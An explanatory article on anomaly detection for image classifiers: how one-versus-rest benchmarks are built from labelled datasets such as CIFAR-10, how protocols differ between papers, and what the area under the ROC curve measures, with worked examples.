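# One-versus-rest anomaly detection benchmarks and what their AUC scores measure

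## The task of flagging unfamiliar inputs

Anomaly detection is the task of picking out inputs that differ from a model's training data. In image recognition, an anomaly detector works beside a classifier or in place of one. It scores each incoming image and flags those with high scores, so that a person or a fallback system can take over. Researchers often test these detectors on relabelled classification datasets, where one class of images counts as normal and all the others count as anomalies. They report the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the chance that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal image. An AUC of 1 means perfect separation, and random scoring gives 0.5. How useful an AUC score is depends on what the detector has to do in practice.

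### Why a classifier needs a separate alarm

An image classifier has a fixed list of K classes. For an image x, the network computes one raw score f_k(x) for each class k and turns the raw scores into shares with the softmax function:

$$p(k \mid x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{r=1}^{K} e^{f_r(x)}}$$

The shares of the K classes add up to 1, so there is no share for "none of these". The network outputs the class with the largest share, and people usually treat that share as the network's confidence. But it measures only how far the raw score of that class is above the others. In a network with three classes, raw scores of 12, 6 and 6 give the leading class a share of 99.5 percent. Raw scores of 2, −4 and −4 give it the same share, although all three are ten lower. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (Spigler, 2017) explains that a classifier divides the whole space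 of possible inputs among its training classes, so it assigns one of those classes even to a new kind of object or an image that no human could recognise.

Species identification is a good example of this. Monitoring stations lure moths with ultraviolet light and photograph them, and a classifier identifies the species. *Open-Insect* (Chen, Lang and colleagues, 2025) presents a large test collection built around this use. Its classifier for Central America covers 636 moth species, but the forest holds many more. The paper cites estimates that 86 percent of land species, and over 80 percent of insect species, are still undescribed. Of the more than two million described species, only 65 percent have any record in the main international database of sightings. Many classifiers also cover only a regional checklist, so a well-known moth from elsewhere is as unfamiliar to them as an undescribed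 one.

More training images and classes do not obviously solve this problem. *Nearest-Class Mean and Logits Agreement for Wildlife Open-Set Recognition* (Huo, Muthivhi and colleagues, 2025) cites SpeciesNet, a wildlife model with more than 60 million training images and about 2,000 animal classes, which still has no way to identify an animal as lying outside its list. Some newer models can recognise a species without training photographs of it, but they do so from its scientific name, a reference image or a DNA barcode (Chen and colleagues), none of which is available for an undescribed species.

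Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that ReLU networks can become arbitrarily confident on inputs far from the training data. ReLU networks are a very common design whose units pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and is linear inside each. As an input x is multiplied by a growing factor α, it eventually stays in a single region, where every class score is a straight-line function of α. The score with the largest slope then exceeds the others by a margin that grows without limit, so the softmax probability of that class tends to 1. This holds for almost every x, provided that no two classes have identical linear parts in a region.

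The theorem doesn't directly cover photographs, because it relies on scaling an input up without limit and pixel values have a maximum, so measurements matter more. Hein and colleagues tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes such as cats and trucks. Its average top confidence was 0.949 on new CIFAR-10 images, 0.800 on photographs of house numbers and 0.825 on artificial noise. The house numbers belonged to none of the ten classes, but a user who read the outputs one at a time would have had little reason to doubt most of them.

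### From image to flag

A detector gives each input an anomaly score, with higher values for more anomalous inputs. The simplest choice reuses the classifier. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) uses the negative of the highest softmax probability, so that low confidence becomes a high anomaly score. Hendrycks and Gimpel warned that this probability is misleading when viewed in isolation, but a detector only needs to compare it with the network's confidence on familiar inputs. For example, a confidence of 0.80 may look high, but it is low for a network that averages 0.949 on familiar images.

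The comparison does not always separate the two groups well. Hein and colleagues found that a cut-off that let through 95 percent of the CIFAR-10 images also let through 78.3 percent of the house numbers. The same simple score does better on moths, where Chen and colleagues compared 38 methods, many far more elaborate, and found it to be a strong baseline.

The cut-off is the threshold, and an input whose score lies above it gets a flag. Two rates then describe the alarm. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of anomalies that it flags, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of normal inputs that it flags by mistake. (Both definitions treat the anomaly as the positive case, as Chen and colleagues do. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *OpenOOD*, a widely used testing toolkit, count normal images as positive, so a "false positive" in their tables is an anomaly that slipped through.)

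A recent insect classifier contains the whole chain in one system. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CUBE*, start from the observation that an unknown insect often isn't odd-looking at all. It may share its wing shape and colours with one known species, which then absorbs it with high confidence. Distance from all known species taken together is a poor guide in such a case, and what matters is whether the insect falls outside the range of the one species it resembles. The system works through an image x as follows:

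1. The classifier proposes a species ŷ.
2. A base score adds −log p(ŷ | x) to a term that grows as the image's features move away from the average for that species. A confidence of 0.95 contributes about 0.05 to this score, and a confidence of 0.5 contributes about 0.69.
3. Further scores cover other grounds for doubt, for instance whether the image lies closer to a stored profile of some species off the list, and whether a separate biological model finds the proposed name plausible.
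4. The system rescales each score by its mean and spread on known species, so that all are in comparable units, and takes a weighted sum.
5. If the sum exceeds the threshold, the system rejects the image as unknown. Otherwise it outputs a species name.

The rescaling in step 4 uses images of known species only. It has to, since nobody has a representative sample of the unknown ones.

The response to a flagged input depends on the application, as does the harm a wrong flag can do. The mildest response is to refuse to classify the input. In *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2021) give the example of a food classifier, which should reject a selfie rather than label it as a dish. *Explorations of the Softmax Space* (2025) describes a lightweight add-on to existing networks that returns "unknown" when an output lies too far from the usual pattern. A car can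 warn the driver and hand over control, and Hein and colleagues mention two other fallbacks, redundant sensors and a human doctor who checks the diagnosis. In *Detecting semantic anomalies*, Ahmed and Courville (2019) want systems to request expert help when they encounter a possible new species or, in medicine, a disease they have no category for.

Few taxonomists are available, though, and camera traps produce images continuously. An alarm with an FPR of 5 percent would raise about 900 false flags on the 18,163 test photographs of known moths in the Central American collection, and someone would have to check each one. The AUC measures how well a detector ranks images, so choosing a threshold under these limits is a separate problem.

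Flagging unfamiliar inputs is also a different task from detecting mistakes. A classifier that confuses two moth species it was trained to recognize has made an error on familiar material. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey of recent methods, treats that problem separately as misclassification detection. The two tasks are easy to mix up because the simple confidence score is used for both.

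### What counts as unfamiliar

The normal class is the class whose images the detector learns from and should accept. ("Normal" has nothing to do with the bell curve.) An anomaly is a test input that does not belong to the normal data. Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020), in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection*, make this exact with a probability density p⁺ that describes normal data. The anomalies are the inputs where that density is low:

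$$\mathcal{A} = \{x : p^{+}(x) \le \tau\}$$

Here τ is a threshold small enough that normal inputs rarely fall below it. The definition assumes that normal data concentrate in a limited region, while anomalies may lie anywhere else. In practice p⁺ is rarely known, so a detector has to estimate it or use a substitute, such as distance to the training images.

Even a good estimate can measure the wrong thing. Ruff and colleagues show a white cat that, pixel by pixel, resembles a white dog more than other cats. A detector of non-cats that works on raw pixels will perform poorly on such images, however much data it gets.

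Images can differ from the training data in two ways. A semantic shift is a change in what an image shows, such as a new kind of object. A non-semantic shift, which many papers call "covariate shift", is a change in how the image looks while the content stays the same, for example because of another camera, other lighting or stronger compression. Taken literally, the term out-of-distribution (OOD) covers both, since it means an input drawn from a different distribution than the training data. But users mostly want opposite responses to the two. Huo and colleagues describe a wildlife model that learned from daylight photographs and then receives infrared images taken at night. The images look nothing like the training data, but they show species the model has learned, so the system should name the animals rather than reject the images.

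Ahmed and Courville argue more generally that detecting OOD inputs makes little sense until someone has said what the model is for. A kitchen with a bed in the middle is an anomaly for a model that classifies scenes, but not for one that recognises objects, which should identify the bed as confidently there as in a bedroom.

However, some applications do need an alarm for surface changes. In factory inspection, the object stays the same and the anomaly is a scratch on it. Yang and colleagues add high-risk uses such as medical image classification, where a cautious operator may prefer a model that rejects anything unlike its training images, including images from a new scanner. So someone has to decide for each application which of the two kinds of shift to flag.

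You also can't tell from a detector's score which kind of change affected it. Chen and colleagues tested this on moth photographs by masking parts of the images. The confidence score had an AUC of 0.80 on the intact images and 0.76 with the background masked. With the insect masked, the AUC fell to 0.47, about what guessing would give, so the detector was responding to the moth, at least in that collection.

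### Overlapping names for the task

The literature has several names for this work. Yang and colleagues sorted the tasks mainly by the kind of shift, the number of normal classes and whether the system must also classify the normal inputs. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add one-class classification, which they treat as the extreme case of open-set recognition with a single known class. Put together, the two accounts come to roughly this:

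| Task | What the detector is given | What it must flag | Must it also name the class? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anomaly detection | Normal examples, treated as one group without class labels | Any departure from normal, semantic or not | No |
| Novelty detection | Normal examples from one class or several | New kinds of object | No |
| One-class classification | Examples of a single class | Everything outside that class | No |
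| Open-set recognition | Several labelled classes | Objects from classes off the list | Yes |
| OOD detection | Several labelled classes, sometimes with outside images as well | Inputs from another distribution, in practice mostly new classes | Usually |
| Outlier detection | One whole collection, with the oddities already in it | Members that differ markedly from the majority | No |

In practice, the available labels determine how a detector can score an input. A detector trained on several labelled classes can use a classifier's outputs, but one trained on a single class has no classes to compare and needs another way to compute its score.

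Papers use the names of these tasks inconsistently, so it is safer to identify a task by what the detector was given and what it had to flag. Salehi and colleagues reserve "anomaly detection" for training data that may contain some unfiltered anomalies and "novelty detection" for clean data, but they acknowledge that authors use the terms interchangeably. Ahmed and Courville say "anomaly detection" for a task with many labelled classes, which the table would put under open-set recognition, and *Open-Set Plankton Recognition* (2025) reports that plankton researchers do the same. Ruff and colleagues describe a finer distinction (if cats are normal, a dog is an anomaly, a rare breed such as the LaPerm is an outlier, and a newly bred variety is a novelty), but they then drop it because they consider the methods essentially the same for all three.

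### Testing without the real anomalies

In all of these tasks, the anomalies that matter are the ones nobody anticipated. Ruff and colleagues observe that labelled anomalies often don't exist, and that where they do, they rarely cover all the ways an input can be anomalous. Giving the classifier an extra class called "other" doesn't solve this problem, because someone has to choose the training images for that class. A test needs anomalies too, so its designer must pick stand-ins for the unanticipated ones.

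Chen and colleagues were unusually explicit about what their unfamiliar inputs represented. They had very few photographs of truly new species, so they used described species instead. Moths recorded in or just around each region, but absent from the classifier's list, represented undescribed local species. Australian moths represented invasive arrivals, and 35,000 photographs of other insects and arachnids represented whatever else ends up in a trap. The AUC varied with the group used. For the North American classifier, the same confidence score reached an AUC of 0.87 against the local moths and 0.94 against both the Australian moths and the non-moths.

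The team could also compare the stand-ins with the kind of moths they represented, which most test designers can't do. It had collected 197 photographs on Barro Colorado Island in Panama, showing 133 species that the classifier did not cover. Judging by their DNA, more than fifty of those species are probably new to science. Methods that separated the local stand-ins well also tended to catch more of the island's species, at a threshold that flagged fewer than 5 percent of known moths. This is decent support for using near relatives as substitutes for undescribed moths, but the sample is small, comes from one island, and doesn't show how well the methods detect other kinds of anomalies, such as a fogged lens.

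Few datasets come with an expert's reasoning about which anomalies are likely to appear. The usual shortcut is to use the dataset's existing class labels, treating one class as normal and the remaining classes as stand-ins for anomalies.

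## Turning a labelled image dataset into one-versus-rest tests

A one-versus-rest benchmark uses each class of a labelled dataset as the normal class in one test. A dataset with ten classes therefore yields ten tests, each with its own detector. Researchers usually publish the average of the ten AUCs.

### The protocol

Golan and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection Using Geometric Transformations*, set out the procedure explicitly while testing a detector that learns to recognise how an image has been flipped, shifted or rotated. For a dataset with C classes, it runs as follows:

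1. Choose a class c as the normal class.
2. Collect the training images of class c and set all other training images aside.
3. Train a detector on the collected images alone, so that it sees no anomalies.
4. Score every image in the test set, whatever its class.
5. Relabel the test images. Those of class c become normal and all others become anomalous.
6. Compare the scores with the new labels and compute one AUC.
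7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 with different random seeds, then start again with the next class.

With R seeds per class, the benchmark figure is

$$\overline{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{CR}\sum_{c=1}^{C}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\mathrm{AUC}_{c,r}$$

The dataset's labels do only two jobs here. They select the training images in step 2 and supply the correct answers in step 5. The detector itself never receives a label. No step sets a threshold either, and Golan and El-Yaniv state that they ignore that problem completely. (Their own score runs the other way, with higher values for more normal images, but flipping its sign turns it into an anomaly score.)

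One-versus-rest anomaly detection differs from ordinary classification, although both use the same images and classes. *Deep Anomaly Detection by Residual Adaptation* (Deecke, Ruff and colleagues, 2020) warns against confusing the two. A classifier trains on all ten classes together to tell them apart, whereas a one-versus-rest detector for dogs trains only on images of dogs, and the other nine classes appear only in the test.

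Golan and El-Yaniv ran each method with five seeds, except for a few slow methods that they ran once. On CIFAR-10, their detector's average AUC was 86.0. (These papers mostly give AUCs in percent, so 86.0 means 0.860.) Its class averages ranged from 72.4 with cats as the normal class to 95.7 with automobiles. The standard error over the five seeds was at most 0.5 for any class, so the choice of normal class mattered far more than the random seed. Seeds can matter much more for other methods. The standard error for DAGMM, a rival that estimates the density of compressed images, reached 11.4 points when sneakers were the normal class, so a single run of such a method is weak evidence of its average performance.

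### The datasets and their sample sizes

The usual choice is CIFAR-10, which holds 60,000 colour photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in ten equal classes: airplanes, automobiles, birds, cats, deer, dogs, frogs, horses, ships and trucks. Its standard split has 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images. With dogs as the normal class, the detector trains on 5,000 dog photographs, and the other 45,000 training images go unused. The test set contains 1,000 dogs and 9,000 anomalies. A full run trains ten models, one for each normal class, or fifty with five random seeds per class. Each test image appears in all ten tests, once as a normal image and nine times as an anomaly.

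CIFAR-100 contains photographs in 100 classes, with 500 training images and 100 test images in each. Golan and El-Yaniv considered 500 images too few to train a detector, so they used the dataset's 20 superclasses, which combine five classes each. Each task then has 2,500 training images, 500 normal test images and 9,500 anomalies. Superclasses such as "household electrical devices" and "non-insect invertebrates" make the normal class more varied than a single class would. Their detector had an average AUC of 78.7 over the 20 tasks but only 58.0 on the invertebrates, and they suspected that the variety within the normal class caused the low score.

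Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues (2019), in *Using Self-Supervised Learning Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, wanted a harder test with larger images. They picked 30 classes from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, including acorns, banjos, forklifts and volcanoes. They avoided pairs with an obvious overlap, such as bees and honeycombs, because a photograph of one may well show the other. Each class has 1,300 training images and 100 test images, 50 from ImageNet's validation set and 50 that the team collected. The test set for each task therefore has 100 normal images and 2,900 anomalies.

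Golan and El-Yaniv also use Fashion-MNIST, which has small greyscale pictures of clothes and shoes, and CatsVsDogs, which has larger photographs of cats and dogs. Fashion-MNIST is a drop-in replacement for MNIST, an older set of handwritten digits that also appears in many one-versus-rest tests. CatsVsDogs has only two classes, so it gives two tasks, the fewest possible, and cats are the only anomalies for a dog detector.

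| Dataset | Tasks | Training images per task | Normal test images | Anomalous test images | Share of anomalies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 10 | 6,000 | 1,000 | 9,000 | 90% |
| CIFAR-100, superclasses | 20 | 2,500 | 500 | 9,500 | 95% |
| ImageNet, 30 classes | 30 | 1,300 | 100 | 2,900 | 97% |
| CatsVsDogs | 2 | 10,000 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 50% |

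When the classes are equally large, the share of anomalies is (C − 1)/C, which rises with the number of classes, C. The 90 percent share in a ten-class dataset results from using the whole test set and was not chosen as a realistic base rate.

### History of the design

Training on a single class is much older than these image benchmarks. In *Deep One-Class Classification*, Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018) trace the term "one-class classification" to a 1993 paper by Moya and colleagues. One practical reason for training this way, they write, is that engineers who monitor a machine often have plenty of data from its normal operation but few or no recordings of faults.

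*A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem* (Emmott, Das and colleagues, 2015) reports that researchers were already building test data by declaring one or more classes of a classification dataset anomalous, and cites examples from 2008. Most of these researchers left the datasets otherwise unchanged, but Kim and Scott removed part of the anomalous class to make anomalies rarer.

In 2018, Ruff and colleagues applied the one-class idea to deep networks with Deep SVDD, which trains a network to map normal images into a small sphere and uses the distance from the sphere's centre as the anomaly score. They tested it on MNIST and CIFAR-10. Golan and El-Yaniv describe that paper's setup as identical to their own, so they copied its CIFAR-10 results, which average 64.8, into their table. Golan and El-Yaniv believed they were the first to use datasets such as CIFAR-100 in this setup.

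Much of the benchmark's appeal is that researchers can compare a new method with old ones without rerunning them, because the dataset is public, its split is fixed and the result is a single number. In 2020, Deecke and colleagues listed ten papers from the previous three years that reported results on the CIFAR-10 version. Their method raised the best average AUC from 96.1 to 99.0, which left almost no room for improvement.

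Researchers still use the benchmark. *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?* (Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues, 2026) tests autoencoders on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. These networks compress an image and rebuild it, and a poor reconstruction marks an anomaly. On CIFAR-10, the paper's best method scored 71.7, averaged over the ten choices of normal class, against 69.6 for the strongest of the eleven methods it was compared with.

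That looks odd next to the 99.0 from six years earlier. The main difference is what the detectors could learn from. Deecke and colleagues started from a network trained on ImageNet and used CIFAR-100 images as stand-ins for anomalies during training, while Yamaç and colleagues trained only on normal images. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because Golan and El-Yaniv's detector had reached 86.0 in 2018 with normal images alone. That detector isn't in the 2026 paper's summary table for CIFAR-10, though Yamaç and colleagues acknowledge that their method trails detectors of this kind on several CIFAR-100 superclasses. A "best" result on this benchmark is therefore only the best among the methods in a particular table.

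### Same benchmark name, different tests

Even a single method can have two published scores. Hendrycks and colleagues list Golan and El-Yaniv's detector with a CIFAR-10 average of 82.3, but the original paper reports 86.0. With automobiles as the normal class, the two scores are 84.8 and 95.7. Both teams describe the same division into one normal class and nine anomalous ones, so the difference probably comes from how they trained or scored the network. It is large enough to affect comparisons. Hendrycks and colleagues' own method, without outside images, averaged 90.1, which is 7.8 points above their figure for the older detector but only 4.1 above the original one.

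Other differences come from changes to the protocol:

- **Choosing when to stop training.** Golan and El-Yaniv fixed the size of their network before running any experiment. Yamaç and colleagues followed an existing protocol that saves several versions of a network during training and picks one with a validation set. That set includes anomalies, so information about anomalies does reach the detector, even though it never trains on them.
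- **The number of normal classes.** In a separate MNIST experiment, Yamaç and colleagues treated the digits 4, 5 and 7 together as normal and the other seven digits as anomalies, after a 2025 study by Bouman and Heskes. Their best AUC there was 0.929. It describes one task with a mixed normal class, so it can't be set beside an average over ten single-digit tasks.
- **The level of the labels.** An average over the 20 superclasses of CIFAR-100 comes from broader normal classes and larger training sets than an average over its 100 basic classes would.

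The ratio of normal images to anomalies also matters, more for some measures than others. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5 at any ratio, but its AUPR, the area under the curve of precision against TPR, is roughly the share of anomalies in the test set. Golan and El-Yaniv report both measures for a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around the training data, applied here to raw pixels. With anomalies as the positive case, its average AUPR was 94.2 on CIFAR-10 and 55.3 on CatsVsDogs. Its AUCs were 62.0 and 51.7. The method was weak on both datasets, and the 94.2 mostly reflects a test set in which nine out of ten images are anomalies.

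### Why researchers borrow class labels

Emmott and colleagues say that a good anomaly benchmark should take its normal data from one real process and its anomalies from a different real process. This rules out taking the rarest normal examples and calling them anomalies. Most detectors look for statistical outliers, in the hope that these are also the anomalies someone cares about. If a test's anomalies were chosen for being outliers, the test could not show whether that hope was justified.

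Class labels meet this requirement with little effort. Photographs of trucks are real, and they differ from photographs of dogs because they show something else, not because they are unusual photographs of dogs. Emmott and colleagues also ask for many benchmarks, so that researchers don't tune their methods to a handful of problems. A dataset with C classes supplies C tests without further labelling, but the ten CIFAR-10 tests provide less evidence than ten separate datasets would, because they all reuse the same 10,000 test images.

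The alternatives are harder to come by or less realistic. In their later review, Ruff and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by how their makers obtained the anomalies:

- **Leaving classes out.** The maker declares one or more classes of a labelled dataset normal and the rest anomalous. One-versus-rest is the version with a single normal class. The review cautions that the resulting anomalies are all of one broad type, so a test may contain no simple faults such as added noise.
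- **Synthetic anomalies.** The maker alters existing data or generates new examples. MNIST-C, for instance, adds fifteen kinds of corruption to the handwritten digits, including blur and stripes. This gives full control over the anomalies, but the maker may not know what real ones look like or how to imitate them.
- **Real anomalies.** An expert labels anomalies that actually occurred. MVTec-AD contains fifteen sets of factory images with manufacturing defects. The expert can also mark the faulty pixels, which shows whether a detector reacted to the right part of the image.

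The review calls labelled real anomalies the ideal case, but such data can only include anomalies that someone has already encountered. Emmott and colleagues add that privacy or security concerns often keep the data from the public. In fraud and computer security, people also design new anomalies to avoid detection.

Emmott and colleagues asked that each benchmark made by relabelling a dataset come with a description of the problem it poses, and they proposed several properties to measure.

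The difficulty of a data point is how easily it could pass for a member of the other group. To estimate it, they trained an ordinary classifier with access to the true labels. If that classifier gives a true anomaly a 0.2 probability of being normal, the difficulty of the point is 0.2. The frequency is the share of anomalies in the data. Variety describes how much the anomalies differ from one another, which they measured by comparing the spread of the two groups:

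$$\log\left(\frac{\hat{\sigma}_n^2}{\hat{\sigma}_a^2}\right)$$

Here σ̂²ₙ is the variance of the normal points and σ̂²ₐ is the variance of the anomalies. A negative value means the anomalies are more scattered than the normal points, and a positive value means they are more tightly packed. A detector that looks for sparse regions can miss tightly packed anomalies, because a dense cluster of them looks much like normal data. The last property was the amount of irrelevant information, which was increased by adding meaningless measurements.

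Emmott and colleagues varied these properties across 19 public datasets of numerical measurements to produce 25,685 benchmarks, then ran eight detectors on each. In 41 percent of the benchmarks, no detector had an AUC that clearly beat a random ranking, by a strict statistical test. The share was 73 percent when one point in 1,000 was an anomaly and 24 percent when one in 20 was. Part of this difference comes from sample size. Each benchmark was capped at 6,000 points, so the rarest setting left at most six anomalies, which makes it hard to show that a detector beats a random ranking. A CIFAR-10 task has 9,000 anomalies, which helps make its AUC more stable.

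Measured by these properties, though, a CIFAR-10 task is unusual. Its anomaly frequency is 0.9, while the highest that Emmott and colleagues set was 0.1, and they cite estimates of one in 100,000 or fewer for many security applications. Its anomalies show nine kinds of object, while its normal images show only one. The protocol doesn't measure the task's difficulty, which depends on the classes in the dataset.

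Comparing the frequencies needs some care because the detectors in the 2015 study learned from an unlabelled mixture of normal points and anomalies, so more anomalies meant more contaminated training data. In a one-versus-rest test, the training images are all normal, and the 90 percent anomaly rate applies only to the test set.

### Leave-one-class-out and cross-dataset tests

Two other designs also build tests from existing datasets. A leave-one-class-out benchmark reverses the roles, so that all classes but one are normal and the held-out class is the anomaly. A cross-dataset benchmark keeps the whole original dataset as normal and takes its anomalies from somewhere else. For CIFAR-10, the three designs compare as follows:

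| Design | Normal training images | Anomalies in the test | What the average covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-versus-rest | 5,000, from one class | 9,000 images from the other nine classes | Ten normal classes |
| Leave-one-class-out | 45,000, from nine classes | 1,000 images from the held-out class | Ten held-out classes |
| Cross-dataset | 50,000, from all ten classes | Images from other datasets, or artificial ones | The sources of anomalies |

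Ahmed and Courville used the leave-one-class-out design to study semantic anomalies. They and others have argued that it is harder than one-versus-rest because the detector has to learn several kinds of normal object at once. When Deecke and colleagues ran the same version of their method on both designs, its average AUC on CIFAR-10 was 98.8 for one-versus-rest and 94.7 for leave-one-class-out. This fits that argument, though it is only one method's result.

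Papers also differ in whether the detector uses class labels for the normal images. Ahmed and Courville tested detectors that rely on a classifier's confidence, and training that classifier requires these labels. Deecke and colleagues pooled the normal classes and ignored their labels.

Deecke and colleagues followed Ahmed and Courville in reporting average precision, a common way to compute AUPR. The method that had an AUC of 94.7 had an average precision of 72.7, compared with about 10 for random scoring. On STL-10, which has larger photographs but only 500 labelled training images per class, its average precision was 40.0.

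Because both designs and both measures are used on the same ten classes, it is easy to report a score under the wrong one. Deecke and colleagues compare their 94.7 with an AUC of 65.7 for OCGAN, an earlier method, and present both as leave-one-class-out results. Yamaç and colleagues list OCGAN at 65.6 in their table of one-versus-rest results. The two OCGAN figures are so close that they may well be the same result, in which case one of the papers lists it under the wrong design.

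A cross-dataset test needs only one trained model, which is tested on several collections of anomalies. Hendrycks and colleagues trained on all of CIFAR-10 and drew anomalies from eight sources: two kinds of random noise, computer-generated blobs, textures, house numbers, two collections of scenes, and CIFAR-100, whose classes do not overlap with those of CIFAR-10. The simple confidence score had an average AUC of 91.4, ranging from 87.2 on CIFAR-100 to 97.5 on one of the noise sets. Images from another source can also differ from the normal ones in resolution, framing or processing, so such a test may mix semantic and non-semantic shift.

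The choice of design also determines which detectors can be tested. Golan and El-Yaniv ran a cross-dataset test with CIFAR-10 as normal and shrunken ImageNet photographs as anomalies. An adapted version of their detector, trained with the class labels, had an AUC of 95.7, and ODIN, which works on a classifier's outputs, had 92.1. ODIN needs several labelled classes, so it could not be used in their one-versus-rest tests.

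## The area under the ROC curve and why it is reported

A one-versus-rest test produces two lists of scores, one for the normal test images and one for the anomalies. The AUC summarizes them in a single number. It depends only on how often an anomaly scores higher than a normal image, so it can be computed without choosing a threshold or expressing the scores in a particular unit.

### From thresholds to pairs

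Let A be the anomaly score of a randomly chosen anomaly and N the score of a randomly chosen normal image. At a threshold t, the true and false positive rates are

$$\mathrm{TPR}(t) = P(A > t), \qquad \mathrm{FPR}(t) = P(N > t)$$

Lowering t can never reduce either rate, because every flagged image stays flagged. The ROC curve (short for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from signal detection) plots the TPR on the vertical axis against the FPR on the horizontal axis for every possible t. It starts at the bottom left, where t is above every score and no image is flagged, and ends at the top right, where every image is flagged. A perfect detector flags every anomaly before the first normal image, so its curve runs straight up the left side and then along the top. Random scores give a curve close to the diagonal.

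Suppose three normal images score 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and four anomalies score 0.2, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. As the threshold drops past one score after another, the rates change like this:

| Threshold drops past | Newly flagged | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | Anomaly | 1/4 | 0 |
| 0.7 | Anomaly | 2/4 | 0 |
| 0.6 | Normal image | 2/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.5 | Anomaly | 3/4 | 1/3 |
| 0.3 | Normal image | 3/4 | 2/3 |
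| 0.2 | Anomaly | 1 | 2/3 |
| 0.1 | Normal image | 1 | 1 |

The result is a staircase. Each anomaly moves it up by 1/4 and each normal image moves it right by 1/3, so the area underneath consists of three strips:

$$\tfrac{1}{3}\left(\tfrac{2}{4} + \tfrac{3}{4} + 1\right) = 0.75$$

The height of each strip is the share of anomalies that score above one particular normal image. For the normal image at 0.6, that share is one half, because only the anomalies at 0.7 and 0.9 score higher. Adding up the areas of the strips therefore gives the share of anomaly-normal pairs in which the anomaly scores higher. The anomaly at 0.2 outscores one normal image, the one at 0.5 outscores two, and the other two outscore all three. That makes 9 of the 12 pairs, or 0.75 again.

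The same thing works for continuous scores. If A has density f_A and N has density f_N, the steps, which a short online note called *Probability interpretation of AUC* (2021) also sets out, are

$$\begin{aligned}\mathrm{AUC} &= \int_0^1 \mathrm{TPR}\; d(\mathrm{FPR}) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \mathrm{TPR}(t)\, f_N(t)\, dt \\ &= \int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\int_t^{\infty} f_A(x)\, f_N(t)\, dx\, dt = P(A > N)\end{aligned}$$

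Lowering the threshold by a small amount dt raises the FPR by f_N(t) dt, which gives the second integral. Writing the TPR as the share of anomalies that score above t gives the double integral, which adds up the probability of every pair of scores in which the anomaly's is higher.

The proof does not depend on the shape of the two distributions. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, considered this its most important feature. They were writing for radiologists, some of whom doubted the approach because the usual calculations assumed bell-shaped scores. They also recalled an older result that the area equals the share of correct picks in experiments where an observer sees two stimuli at once and has to pick the one with the signal. A deployed detector instead gets one image at a time and has to compare its score with a fixed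 threshold.

For m anomalies with scores a₁, …, a_m and n normal images with scores b₁, …, b_n, the AUC is

$$\widehat{\mathrm{AUC}} = \frac{1}{mn}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\mathbf{1}[a_i > b_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = b_j]\right)$$

where each bracket counts 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. Statisticians know this number as the Wilcoxon or Mann–Whitney statistic. A CIFAR-10 task has 9 million pairs, but a program can get the same result by sorting the 10,000 scores and adding up ranks.

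The second term gives half credit for a tie. Hanley and McNeil applied the formula to a reader who had rated 109 brain scans, 51 of them abnormal, on a five-step scale. With so few steps, 310 of the 2,958 pairs tied. The AUC was 0.893, but it would have been 0.841 with ties counted as losses and 0.946 with ties counted as wins. Most image detectors output long decimals, so exact ties are rare. With half credit, a detector that gives every image the same score has an AUC of exactly 0.5.

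### Why benchmarks use it

The most obvious advantage of the AUC is that nobody has to choose a threshold. A sensible threshold depends on how harmful a missed anomaly is and how many false alarms people can check, and neither is defined for CIFAR-10. The AUC instead averages the TPR over all FPRs from 0 to 1, including many that no operator would accept.

The chance level of 0.5 also holds for any mix of normal images and anomalies. The TPR uses only anomalies and the FPR uses only normal images, so changing the size of one group doesn't systematically shift either rate. If the example above contained ten copies of each anomaly, 90 of 120 pairs would be in the right order and the AUC would still be 0.75. The same chance level therefore applies to CIFAR-10, where 90 percent of the test images are anomalies, and to CatsVsDogs, where half are, though the two can differ a lot in difficulty.

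Finally, the AUC depends only on how the score orders the images, so it stays the same under any strictly increasing transformation of the score, such as taking logarithms or multiplying by ten. Golan and El-Yaniv therefore drop several terms of their full score that are the same for every image. More importantly, researchers can compare detectors that use entirely different scores, such as a distance from a centre and a reconstruction error. They can also average the AUCs of ten separately trained detectors without first putting their scores on a common scale.

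The AUC is also the same whichever group a paper counts as positive, provided that the paper flips the sign of the score along with the labels. Papers that make opposite choices therefore report comparable AUCs.

These properties also limit what an AUC measures. Raising the top anomaly score in the example from 0.9 to 900 would leave the AUC unchanged, although it would make that anomaly much easier to catch with a badly chosen threshold.

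### The ideal score depends on the anomalies

There is a best possible score for any given test. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, state it as the likelihood ratio

$$s^*(x) = \frac{p_{\mathrm{anomaly}}(x)}{p_{\mathrm{normal}}(x)}$$

which is how common an input x is among the anomalies relative to how common it is among the normal data. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classic result in statistics, flagging the inputs with the highest ratio gives the largest possible TPR at every FPR. No other score has a ROC curve that rises above this one at any point, so none has a larger area.

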